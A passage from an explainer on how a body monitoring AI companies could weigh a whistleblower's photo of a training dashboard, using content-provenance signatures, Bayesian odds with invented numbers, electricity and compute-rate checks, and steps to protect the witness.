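At an AI company, the employer's rules are more likely than the price of a phone to prevent someone from making a signed recording. If the monitoring body rejected unsigned evidence, companies would have another reason to ban phones. It should therefore announce before the first case that it will investigate unsigned evidence.

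A missing signature does matter when there ought to be one. Suppose a sender claims that a JPEG is the untouched original from a Pixel 10, whose camera app signs every JPEG. If 90% of genuine files with that story carry a signature, and 30% of false ones do (invented numbers), the odds without a signature are

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.10}{0.70} \approx 0.036$$

and the probability falls from 20% to about 3%. The body should first ask how the file travelled, since a messaging app could have removed the manifest without the sender noticing.

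The body should also distinguish missing signatures from failed checks. If the hash doesn't match, it should first ask for the original file. If the signer is unknown, the file deserves little more weight than an unsigned one, even if the signature is intact. If the authority has revoked the certificate, the body needs to find out when and why, because a revocation that covers every camera of one model is much less damning than one made because of this picture.

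### Which follow-up checks add most

The investigating body should first confirm the result it already has by running the validator on its own computer, because an attacker who controls someone else's machine can change the result before it is displayed. The computer should be offline at first. C2PA warns that a manifest can refer to data on a remote server, whose owner could then record the internet address of anyone who opens the file. A company could send a bait photograph to learn who was investigating it. The body should also arrange access to the forensic services of device makers and AI companies, since *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends giving investigators weaker signals that public tools hide.

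These precautions make the first four claims safer, but they add little to the probability that the dashboard was real. The most valuable further checks concern the monitor's data and are hard for the same forger to pass. Records from outside the company are a good place to start. If the run used 20,000 chips and each drew 1.4 kW, including cooling and networking (an assumed figure), the site needed

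$$20{,}000 \times 1.4\ \text{kW} = 28\ \text{MW}$$

for the whole run. The electricity supplier could say whether it delivered that much.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supplier's records would match 80% of genuine leaks and 20% of fabricated ones. A match then multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability after a valid signature from 56% to about 83%. If a state could have staged the signed picture, so the signature added nothing, a match still raises the probability from 20% to 50%. The calculation assumes that the forger didn't choose a site already known to use about 28 MW. High power use could also come from either training or answering customers' questions, so the body would still want the training logs or a second witness.

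The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, recommends asking for several outtakes from different angles, because a whole set is usually harder to edit convincingly than a single image. The extra pictures are useful against an edited photograph but do little against a false dashboard, which a forger can photograph from any angle.

A later picture of the same counter is a stronger test. At 40% of a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, the 20,000 chips would add about $6.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations a day. A counter at $1.10 \times 10^{26}$ should therefore reach about $1.12 \times 10^{26}$ three days later. If it doesn't, the company may have paused the run, or somebody may have invented the numbers without calculating the rate. A careful forger would get the rate right, so the test is much more useful if the body can verify the number of chips independently.

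The body could also ask for a new photograph with a random code on a slip of paper next to the monitor. The code would show that the witness still had access to the room, or to a replica of it, after receiving the request. But every new picture gives the company another entry log to compare, and the witness would have trouble explaining the slip of paper to a colleague who saw it. The body should get what it can from electricity suppliers, chip inventories and former employees before it asks the witness to go back in.
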